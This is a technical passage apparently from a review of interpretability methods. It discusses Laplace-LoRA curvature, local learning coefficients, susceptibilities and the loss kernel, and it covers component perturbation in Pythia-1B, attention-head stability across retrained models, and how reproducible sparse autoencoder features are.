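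Keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix takes less computation, but it can erase the information we want, because a flat direction that mixes several weights is visible only in the off-diagonal entries. In the two-weight model, every entry of H is 1, so the diagonal version treats the two weights as separately determined. With a = 0.1, it gives a variance of 1.8 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the full calculation gives 0.95 and 20.

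Yet *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) found no measurable benefit from richer curvature estimates in models that turn text into vectors, and almost none from including more layers. These results may be specific to the models and uncertainty measures it tested. A method can give useful confidence estimates on ordinary text without finding the directions the data left open.

LoRA also has its own symmetries, because replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix M. At rank 8, this gives 64 directions for each adapted matrix in which the LoRA weights can change without affecting any prediction. An individual weight may therefore look important even though the others could compensate for changing it. This caution is relevant to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which uses Laplace curvature to discourage changes to LoRA weights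 that matter for a model's earlier abilities.

The prior still determines the uncertainty in weight directions that the fine-tuning data don't constrain. By Sharma and colleagues' limit, fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with four possible answers each constrains at most 4,000 directions, while there can be millions of LoRA weights. The estimated uncertainty can still be useful if new questions have gradients similar to those of the training questions. It is least reliable for unfamiliar questions, whose gradients may lie largely in unconstrained directions.

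Comparisons with other methods are consistent with this concern. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over weights during fine-tuning instead of adding one afterwards. It reports the largest improvements in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, when test data differ from the training data. It also finds that methods applied after training remain effective when that difference is small. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also argues that the Laplace approximation assumes a quadratic shape that may hold only near the trained weights. Both papers propose competing methods, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

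Laplace-LoRA assigns no uncertainty to the original weights. Perturbing only the LoRA weights of one model therefore cannot sample the differences between pretraining runs that Eisenstein and colleagues measured in reward models.

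## Can perturbation locate poorly constrained heads and layers?

Laplace-LoRA varies only the weights that fine-tuning adds. Researchers can similarly test a single attention head or layer by changing only its weights and measuring how much the network's predictions change. If the weights can change a lot with little effect, the component looks poorly constrained. This can have several causes. For example, the network may not use the component, or another component may do the same job.

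### Perturbing one component

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applies this approach to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately), for a total of 144 components. Each head has about 2.1 million weights, and each MLP has about 33.6 million.

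For each component, the procedure is:

1. Choose a displacement u, with one entry for each of the component's weights.
2. Multiply each entry by the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, then add the result to the trained weight. An entry of 0.1 therefore moves a weight by a tenth of the typical size.
3. Run the original and modified networks on the same inputs. Compute K(u), the average KL divergence between their predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

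K(u) is zero when u = 0 and is never negative, so the trained network is always a minimum of K. The Hessian of K at that point is the component's Fisher information. However, K depends on the chosen inputs, so a head that is free to vary on one kind of text may be essential for another.

A second limitation is that perturbing one component cannot show what would happen if other components adjusted too. It measures only how tightly the data constrain that component while the rest of the network stays fixed. In the two-weight model, if w₁ = 1 + u and w₂ = 1 + v, the training loss is (u + v)². Moving only the first weight raises the loss by u², and moving only the second raises it by v², so each weight looks constrained, although the training example determines only their sum.

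### Measuring constraint by volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies models in which many weight settings give the same function. It describes the region around a trained network by its volume, instead of only by the curvature of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

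With a single weight and a loss of u², the low-loss settings run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Every direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, so a model whose d weights are all well determined has λ = d/2. The table gives examples with two weights.

| Loss near the trained weights | Low-loss region | Area of the region | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc | πε | 1 |
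| (u + v)² | Strip along u + v = 0 | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | Strip along u = 0 | Proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u²v² | Cross along both axes | Roughly ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| 0 | Everything nearby | Constant | 0 |

The two-weight model has the loss (u + v)². Its coefficient is 1/2, even though it has two parameters, because the data constrain only their sum. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the area of the strip falls by a factor of ten and the area of the disc by a factor of a hundred.

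For the disc and the diagonal strip, λ is half the number of directions with positive curvature, so the Hessian would give the same answer. The losses u⁴ and u²v² have zero curvature in every direction at the minimum, so MacKay's count of well-determined parameters is zero for both, although each loss restricts the weights. The local learning coefficient also accounts for these slower increases in loss, which is its main theoretical advantage over curvature.

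We can define a single component's coefficient in the same way by holding the other weights fixed. These component coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. With the loss (u + v)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does the pair. With u²v², each weight has a coefficient of 0, because moving it alone never raises the loss, but the pair has a coefficient of 1/2.

### Estimating the coefficient

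Computing volumes directly is impossible in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues introduced the usual estimator in 2025. It draws weights from a localized posterior, a probability distribution that favours low loss and stays near the trained network. The density at displacement u is proportional to

exp(−τK(u) − ‖u‖²/2r²).

Here K(u) can be the divergence defined above or the rise in the training loss. Increasing τ, the inverse temperature, makes high-loss weights less likely. Reducing the radius r keeps the draws closer to the trained network.

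The standard way to draw from this distribution is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take a small gradient step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards their trained values and add random noise to each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording the loss.
5. Subtract the trained network's loss from the average recorded loss and multiply the difference by τ.

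To get the estimate for one component, we apply steps 2 and 3 only to that component's weights. Ji and colleagues credit this version to Wang and colleagues, who had used it to separate the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms.

A single direction with curvature μ shows why multiplying by τ gives the coefficient. The loss rises by ½μu², so when r is large, u has a variance of 1/(τμ). The average rise is then 1/(2τ), and multiplying it by τ gives 1/2 regardless of how steep the direction is. With a finite radius, the contribution is

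½ · τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ).

The sum over all directions is half of MacKay's count. For the loss (u + v)², the curvature is 4 along (1, 1), but 2 when only one weight moves, which gives these estimates:

| τr² | Both weights together | One weight alone | Sum of the two separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.995 |

When τr² is large, the estimate counts constrained directions, and the separate estimates count the shared direction twice. When τr² is small, the estimate is nearly proportional to the total curvature, so the separate estimates almost add up to the joint one, even though the constraint on the two weights is entirely shared.

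Real networks have no clear boundary between constrained and free directions. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the quadratic version of the estimate still grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, without levelling off. The number of constrained directions in a head therefore depends on the chosen τr², so heads should be compared only at the same value.

### Susceptibilities

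A coefficient does not show which predictions a component contributes to. We can study this by looking at how losses on particular inputs vary together across perturbed networks. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this kind called the susceptibility.

Suppose the data contained slightly more examples in which token y follows context x. The localized posterior would shift slightly, and so would the average behaviour of each component under it. For a component C, let φ be the rise in overall loss when only C's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the data shift, divided by τ. Differentiating the posterior gives

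χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on predicting y after x and L is the average loss. The right-hand side uses only networks sampled around the original one, so researchers can estimate it without changing the data or retraining.

A negative susceptibility means that the perturbations of C that do the most overall damage also tend to do extra damage to this prediction. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as C supporting the prediction and a positive value as C suppressing it.

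A positive susceptibility may mean only that a prediction depends on the component less than the average prediction does. Suppose two tokens, A and B, are equally common, and moving a component's single weight by u raises the loss on A by 4u² but does not change the loss on B. The average loss then rises by 2u². Subtracting this average leaves an excess loss of 2u² for A and −2u² for B. The susceptibility is therefore −4Var(u²) for A and +4Var(u²) for B, even though the component does not affect B.

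Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, computed a susceptibility for every head, and looked for the main patterns of variation among the heads.

A single pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second, but the smaller patterns contained much of the useful information. They separated the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work had identified, from heads with other roles. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "u v" appeared earlier in a text and "u" appears again, the circuit predicts "v".

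The susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in each token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the two measures contain different information. It also means ablation does not confirm the individual scores, so their main support is the match with the known circuit.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 sequences of tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and described each sequence by its susceptibilities across the model's components. They then linked sequences with similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with many links among their members and few to other sequences.

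The search found 510 clusters. Many grouped tokens by their function instead of their spelling. For example, an opening bracket in a mathematical function such as f(x) fell into a different cluster from one that introduced a multiple-choice option. Different variable names shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the examples.

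Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature. The clusters came from Pythia-14M and the autoencoders from the larger Pythia-70M, so the figure might differ if both came from the same model. The clusters also stayed together when they recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random groups of tokens did not. This suggests that the clusters reflect patterns in the data rather than accidents of one training run, at least for Pythia models trained on the Pile.

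Predictions in the same cluster depend on a model's components in similar ways. The clustering does not show whether training on the same data could have divided the computation among those components differently.

### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare pairs of inputs directly. For inputs z and z′, the loss kernel is the covariance of their losses across networks drawn from a localized posterior:

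K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)).

If the same perturbations damage both predictions, the covariance is positive. If the predictions depend on separate weights that vary independently, it is zero.

Adam and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. The two tasks used separate vocabularies, which encouraged the network to solve them separately. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were close to zero between tasks and much larger within a task. The inputs formed two clear clusters, one for each task, plus a small third cluster of trivial divisions with a numerator of zero. The result fits the theory, but Adam and colleagues had not independently established that the two tasks used different weights.

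They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Photographs with strongly correlated losses often shared colours, textures, shapes or subjects. The overall pattern resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that groups dogs with other mammals and separates animals from objects. The network showed no such structure before training. During training, broad groups appeared before finer ones.

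The diagonal entry K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on a single input. If every sampled network fits the training data, a large value means that the data constrain this prediction relatively weakly. The other entries show which predictions vary together, which could suggest where a shared cause lies. Adam and colleagues warn that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and that the results depend on how strongly the posterior keeps the weights near those of the trained network.

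Susceptibilities and the loss kernel both sample weights by taking noisy gradient steps. Their usual interpretation is valid only if those steps stay at weights where the network still works.

### A test against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues checked whether local measurements agree with what a component does in a language model. They needed a task with a known solution, so they gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of four kinds. The model must keep track of each opening bracket's type until the matching closing bracket is due. When a closing bracket came next, the model's top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. Many of its errors were opening brackets, which were also legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

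Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components using ablations and other interventions, but no geometric measurements. In one check, they removed the directions that encode the open brackets from eight early components, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

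#### The standard sampler leaves the neighbourhood

They then tested the usual sampler on five individual components and the full model, at four points in training, with two runs for each. A run preserved predictions if the network ended within set limits on the KL divergence, the loss and the accuracy. In the table, "movement" is the median distance weights had moved by the end of a run, relative to their typical size. The last column gives the average loss on closing brackets when the sampler moved all the weights of the final model. Without this movement, the model's loss is 1.38.

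| Sampler settings | Movement | Runs that preserved predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very weak pull towards the trained weights | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull towards the trained weights | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Most of the movement came from noise. After s steps of size η, noise alone moves each weight by about √(ηs). For 160 steps with η = 0.00001, this is 0.04, about three times the typical size of a weight. When the pull was very weak, the sampled networks did little better than guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.83.

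The loss of 0.81 has a different cause. The gradient steps trained the model on the bracket strings, so its loss fell below the starting value. The estimated learning coefficient was then negative in most cases, although a true learning coefficient can't be negative.

A stronger pull toward the trained weights kept the networks working. Limiting movement to a twentieth of the typical weight took a pull about 7,000 times the standard strength. But at that strength the loss gradient had a negligible effect on which weights the sampler visited, so the draws came from the Gaussian prior around the trained weights.

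Ji and colleagues did not test the smaller models of Baker, Gordon or Adam and their colleagues, so these results don't show whether the sampler failed in the same way in those models. Distant samples can still be useful. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler's response tracked the gradual appearance of a variable that the model needs for matching brackets, which none of the local measures did. But a response to perturbations that destroy the model's original predictions is not a local learning coefficient.

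#### Agreement with ablation

Ji and colleagues instead used draws with a fixed radius and checked whether each one preserved the predictions. All 256 draws did so for 99.96 per cent of the combinations of component and checkpoint at a radius of 0.025, but for only 52 per cent at 0.2. Within the region where the predictions were preserved, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At a radius of 0.025, the average rise in loss differed from the Fisher prediction by a median of 0.04 per cent.

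They estimated coefficients in the final model with a sampler that evaluates all inputs before accepting or rejecting each move. They compared these estimates with the effect of zeroing each component's output, measured by the KL divergence from the original predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. Components that were harder to perturb therefore tended to matter more for bracket matching.

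The local learning coefficient estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The Fisher trace is the sum of a component's curvatures over all directions, so at these settings the local learning coefficient added almost no information beyond curvature.

For brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation was only 0.16, and it was slightly negative among the heads. That comparison used just 177 positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The choice of perturbation also made a large difference:

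| How the perturbations were scaled | Artificial strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Same absolute scale for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The second version also used a different overall distance, so units may not explain the whole difference. Still, neither 0.64 nor 0.16 is a fixed property of the model. A ranking of its most constrained heads depends on what counts as an equally large change to two different weights.

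#### Changes during training

Pythia has 154 public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Ji and colleagues measured all 144 components at each checkpoint and compared changes in the Fisher trace with changes in the effect of ablation. After they accounted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median correlation was 0.51.

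Most of this agreement came from changes that affected the whole model. Replacing each component's own ablation effects with the median across all components still gave a correlation of 0.50, and using the effects of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. A component's own effects gave a higher correlation than these substitutes for 82 per cent of components, so there was some information specific to individual components. However, a rise in one head's Fisher trace is weak evidence that the head has gained a role.

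Ji and colleagues also combined weights from two checkpoints to find which part of the model caused each change in a component's Fisher trace. On average, the component's own weights accounted for 21 per cent of the change, earlier parts of the model for 35 per cent, and the rest, mainly later layers, for 44 per cent. So a head can become more constrained while its own weights stay the same, because later layers begin to rely on its output or earlier layers send it different inputs.

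Two other measures were more specific to individual components. One scales a component's output slightly up or down and measures the curvature of the resulting loss. Changes in this measure correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of ablation, but at only 0.12 with the median effect across the model. But this is essentially a gentle form of ablation, so it measures how much the output matters rather than how freely the weights can vary.

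The other measure estimates the number of constrained directions at a large τr². Its changes correlated at 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only at 0.09 for the 26 circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more important by producing a stronger output along directions that are already constrained. For example, suppose a weight θ has a trained value of 1 and the network outputs sθ with noise of variance 1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s, but the effect of setting θ to zero is s²/2, so one component can have a much larger effect than another with the same coefficient.

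### Heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer (Ji and colleagues' layer 0) are redundant with one another during much of training. At some checkpoints, removing one head had little effect, while removing all eight greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. The table compares these effects with the learning-coefficient estimates for the group and its members.

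| Training step | Reduction after removing all eight | Sum of reductions after removing each alone | Joint estimate ÷ sum of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.983 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.979 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.942 |

Some values are negative because removing those heads slightly improves the result. At step 32,000, ablating heads one at a time would make them seem hardly to matter, although they are important as a group.

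Scores for individual heads do not solve this problem. Across training, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the single-head ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating the heads together.

Estimating the group's coefficient jointly helps less than expected. If the heads constrain the same directions, the joint estimate should be lower than the sum of the separate ones. In the final model it was 5.8 per cent lower, a clear difference. Ablation showed much stronger redundancy at steps 8,000 and 32,000, but at those steps the joint estimate was only about 2 per cent lower, which could be sampling noise.

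The settings may partly explain why the ratio was close to one. With the loss (u + v)², the ratio of the joint estimate to the sum of the separate estimates is (1 + 2τr²)/(1 + 4τr²). At τr² = 0.01, this is 0.98, even though the two weights are perfectly interchangeable. Ji and colleagues' estimates were in a similar regime, nearly proportional to total curvature, where even complete overlap barely lowers the ratio. A ratio close to one is therefore poor evidence that components are independent.

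Ji and colleagues also measured whether changing one component alters how the network responds to changing another. They compared this with the part of the effect of ablating both components that single ablations do not explain. Over training, the correlation between the two was about 0.15 for 43 pairs from the circuit, 28 of them within the layer-0 group, and 0.05 for control pairs. The result held on new strings, but the correlation is too weak to identify redundant pairs reliably.

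### Unused, redundant or undetermined?

Suppose we find a free component, meaning one whose weights can move without changing the network's predictions on the training data. There are three main possibilities:

- **The network does not use it.** A ReLU unit that always outputs zero is one example.
- **It is redundant.** Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, where a and b both equal 1. The output stays at 1 if either weight becomes 0, but falls to 0 if both do.
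- **The data leave its role undetermined.** For example, if an input is always zero in training, its weight keeps its random initial value, which affects later predictions where the input is not zero.

Ablating the component alone on the training inputs changes nothing in any of these examples. Other tests can separate them:

| Explanation | Ablate it together with its substitute | Ablate it on a wider range of inputs | Compare its effect across retrained copies |
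|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | No change | Little or no effect in most copies |
| Redundant | Large change | Little change while the substitute works | The group matters in every copy |
| Undetermined | No change on training inputs | Predictions can change | The effect differs between copies |

The table describes clear cases, but real components can fit more than one row. In the two-weight model, the first component is unused in the solution (0, 2) but produces the whole output in (2, 0), so the data don't determine its role. "Unused" and "redundant" describe how a particular network works, whereas showing that a role is undetermined requires comparing networks that fit the same data.

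Joint ablation requires some idea of which components could replace one another, because testing every combination is impractical. Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs of components and many more groups of three or more. Susceptibilities would not reveal the redundant pair in a + b − ab, because moving either weight alone never changes the loss. Ji and colleagues started with heads in the same layer, which is a natural choice, but a substitute may also be in a later layer.

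The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Setting the outputs of all eight layer-0 heads to zero reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 1.78 on artificial strings, but replacing each output with its average at that position reduced it by only 0.14. On natural text, the reductions were 2.28 and 1.69. The average outputs therefore preserved most of the heads' effect on artificial strings, while most of their effect on natural text depended on outputs that varied with the input. A test that used only averages and artificial strings could wrongly classify all eight heads as unused.

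A component can also be undetermined even though changing it alone worsens the fit, as with each weight in the two-weight model. In the solution (0, 2), the first weight's component has no effect, but the weight is still constrained because any nonzero value would worsen the fit if the other weight stayed at 2.

### Conditions for a valid local measurement

A local measurement can support a claim about the trained network if it meets these conditions:

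- **The sampled networks still work.** Researchers should check predictions, loss and accuracy for every draw, including on inputs outside the task under study. To claim that the training data leave a component free, they must also check the fit to those data. Preserving predictions on bracket strings is not enough.
- **The trained network is a minimum of the chosen loss.** Otherwise, the sampler can improve the network and produce a negative coefficient. Measuring the divergence from the network's own predictions avoids this.
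- **The loss influences the draws, if the result depends on sampling a posterior.** A second run without the loss gradient, but with the same noise, is a useful control. In Ji and colleagues' test with a very weak pull, the average loss was 10.56 with the gradient and 11.59 without it, so noise caused most of the damage. If the draws come only from the prior, researchers can still report their average loss as a measure of curvature, but they should not treat it as a count of constrained directions.
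- **The sampler has settled.** Several runs from different starting points should give the same answer. Ji and colleagues required four runs to agree before they accepted an estimate for the final model.
- **The ranking survives reasonable changes of scale.** Halving or doubling the radius or τ left Ji and colleagues' rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.975. Changing the relative scale of the weights had a much larger effect, so a stable radius alone is insufficient.
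- **The researchers compare the result with curvature.** If the Fisher trace gives the same ranking, the extra sampling has not shown anything new about which components are constrained.
- **The group is large enough for the claim.** A measurement of one head can only show how free that head is while the others stay fixed. To find freedom that several heads share, researchers have to move them together.

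## Which internal components recur when a network is retrained?

Perturbing a network shows how freely a component can vary near the network's trained state. To find out whether the data determine the component's role, researchers have to compare it with its counterparts in retrained copies. They must first identify the counterpart in each copy, if there is one.

### Finding the counterpart

The same attention heads can appear in a different order within a layer each time a network is trained, so researchers cannot match them by position. They describe each head by a list of numbers, or vector, and compare the vectors, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

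Suppose copy A has two heads that attend to the previous token, while copy B has one such head and one that attends to the start of the text. Their similarities might be:

| | Head B1 (previous token) | Head B2 (start of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A1 (previous token) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Head A2 (previous token) | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Best-match similarity gives each component the score of its closest counterpart. A's heads score 0.95 and 0.90, averaging 0.925. If we start from B, the average is only 0.625, because nothing in A resembles B2. Best matching can therefore overstate agreement when several components share one counterpart, and the result depends on which copy we start from.

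One-to-one matching uses each component only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.625 in both directions. But A2 now scores 0.30 even though B has a very similar head. If A2 is only a spare for A1, one-to-one matching understates how similar the copies are.

Both methods are less reliable when copies distribute the same function across components differently. If a head in A attends equally to the first token and the previous one, and B has a separate head for each, A's head has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of B's heads. This looks like a partial match, although B's two heads may together supply the same information.

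A third approach skips the pairing and compares whole representations, meaning all the numbers a layer produces for each input. Two networks can compute the same function even if their representations differ by a rotation R. If a later layer computes Wx from a representation x, a network with the representation Rx and the weights WRᵀ gets the same result, because WRᵀRx = Wx. The rotation can change every number in the representation, as long as all the weights that produce or use it change to match.

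Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common measure that ignores rotations. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and it equals 1 if Y is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of X.

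CKA can also overstate or understate how similar two networks are. Suppose two networks share one feature with a variance of 100, and each also has ten unrelated features with a variance of 1. CKA is then 10,000/10,010, or 0.999, although ten of the eleven features differ. Now suppose two networks have the same two features, which have equal variance in the first network, but the second network stretches one of them tenfold. CKA falls to 0.71, although we could compute either representation from the other.

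### Attention heads across 1,210 networks

In the largest study of whether attention heads recur, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 GPT-style language models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or sixteen heads per layer, networks with or without MLPs, and two training algorithms. They trained 50 copies of each of these on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), one for each training algorithm. They trained five copies of each on 9 billion tokens.

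They compared heads by their attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table that gives, for each token in a prompt, how much weight the head places on that token and each earlier one. The rows and columns correspond to tokens, so rotating the network's internal representation does not affect the comparison. The stability of a head is calculated as follows:

1. Choose one copy m as the anchor and pick a head i in it.
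2. In another copy n, compare head i with every head j in the same layer. Their similarity is the cosine between their attention patterns, averaged over a set P of 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest similarity.
4. Repeat for all N − 1 other copies and average the results.

If Aₘᵢ(p) is the attention pattern of head i in copy m on prompt p, the stability is

Sᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ [(1/|P|) Σₚ cos(Aₘᵢ(p), Aₙⱼ(p))],

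where the first sum runs over every copy n other than m.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average head stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and other configurations showed a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match a head in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip. Heads in the middle layers were more likely to find their best match in a neighbouring layer.

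#### What a stability of 0.70 means

A score of 0.70 is an average, so it could combine some heads that match almost perfectly with others that have no good counterpart. A head whose function is split between two heads in another training run would also score about 0.7. The score therefore can't be read as the percentage of heads that recur.

Unrelated heads do not score zero either, because attention patterns contain no negative numbers. Suppose one head attends only to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. It falls from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50, even though neither head has changed its behaviour. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. At least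 part of the fall could come from this property of the cosine.

The dip may come partly from a real difference between copies and partly from how heads are matched. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. In a layer where all heads attend to much the same tokens, any head in another copy will be a good match. Middle-layer heads are more specialized, so only a head with the same specialty will match well. Comparing each head's best match with its average match in the same layer would help to separate the two causes.

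Heads can also differ despite a high score. An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to but not what information it copies from them, so two heads with identical patterns may affect the network differently.

#### Weight decay and the residual stream

Half of the configurations used Adam, a standard training algorithm, without weight decay, and the other half used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Stability was clearly higher with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, but only slightly higher in shallow models with MLPs. Accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. In GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate, so weight decay may not explain the whole improvement there. The smaller models used the same learning rate for both algorithms.

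Bali and colleagues suggest that heads become unstable partly because their weights grow too large. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The two-layer models provide no further evidence, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

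Weight decay can make every copy reach the same solution even when the data allow many, as in the two-weight model. Higher stability under weight decay therefore does not show that the data constrain the heads more tightly.

In every configuration, the residual stream differed less between copies than the heads did. The residual stream is the running total to which each head and MLP adds its output, and later layers take it as input. Copies can build a similar total from different contributions, as the solutions of the two-weight model do. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why copies with different heads make similar predictions. The size of the gap has no clear meaning, though, because they measured the residual stream with a version of CKA and the heads with cosines between attention patterns, and the two scores are not on the same scale.

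#### Unstable heads can matter

In deeper layers, the heads that fail to recur seem to matter more than their stable neighbours. Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero in the anchor copy and recorded the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then correlated this increase with stability among the heads in each layer, and the correlations became more negative in deeper layers.

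The evidence for this trend is weak because the correlations were small and noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. The result does not show that unstable heads are generally more important, but it gives no reason to ignore them. In principle, a component can be essential in one copy of the network and unused in another, as in the two-weight model.

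### Retraining the interpretability tool

A component can also fail to recur because researchers retrained the tool that found it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept each language model fixed and trained several sparse autoencoders on its activations. An autoencoder's encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder reconstructs the original activations by adding up the features' fixed directions, weighted by these strengths.

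The autoencoders were all trained on activations from the same language model and differed only in their initial weights. Differences between them therefore show how loosely the activations constrain the choice of features, but not how loosely the text constrained the language model itself.

In the main test, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features one-to-one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42 per cent of features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

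The overlap depended heavily on the settings, so no single figure describes how reproducible autoencoder features are. The overlap was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Adding features reduced it, and longer training increased it. An older design that penalizes the total strength of the active features gave more overlap than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

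Features with no counterpart can still be easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't show that a feature will recur. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

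#### Shared regions without shared features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another run would contain a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The average probability was about 0.75, and most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because these autoencoders had half as many features and the comparison used only decoder directions.

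The choice between best-match and one-to-one matching made little difference in either study. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the two methods produced sets of matched features that overlapped by 98 per cent. The choice could matter more for attention heads, because a layer has only a few candidates and some may be able to substitute for one another.

Unstable features had much less effect than stable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Bali and colleagues report the opposite tendency for heads in deep layers, so stability alone is a poor guide to a component's importance.

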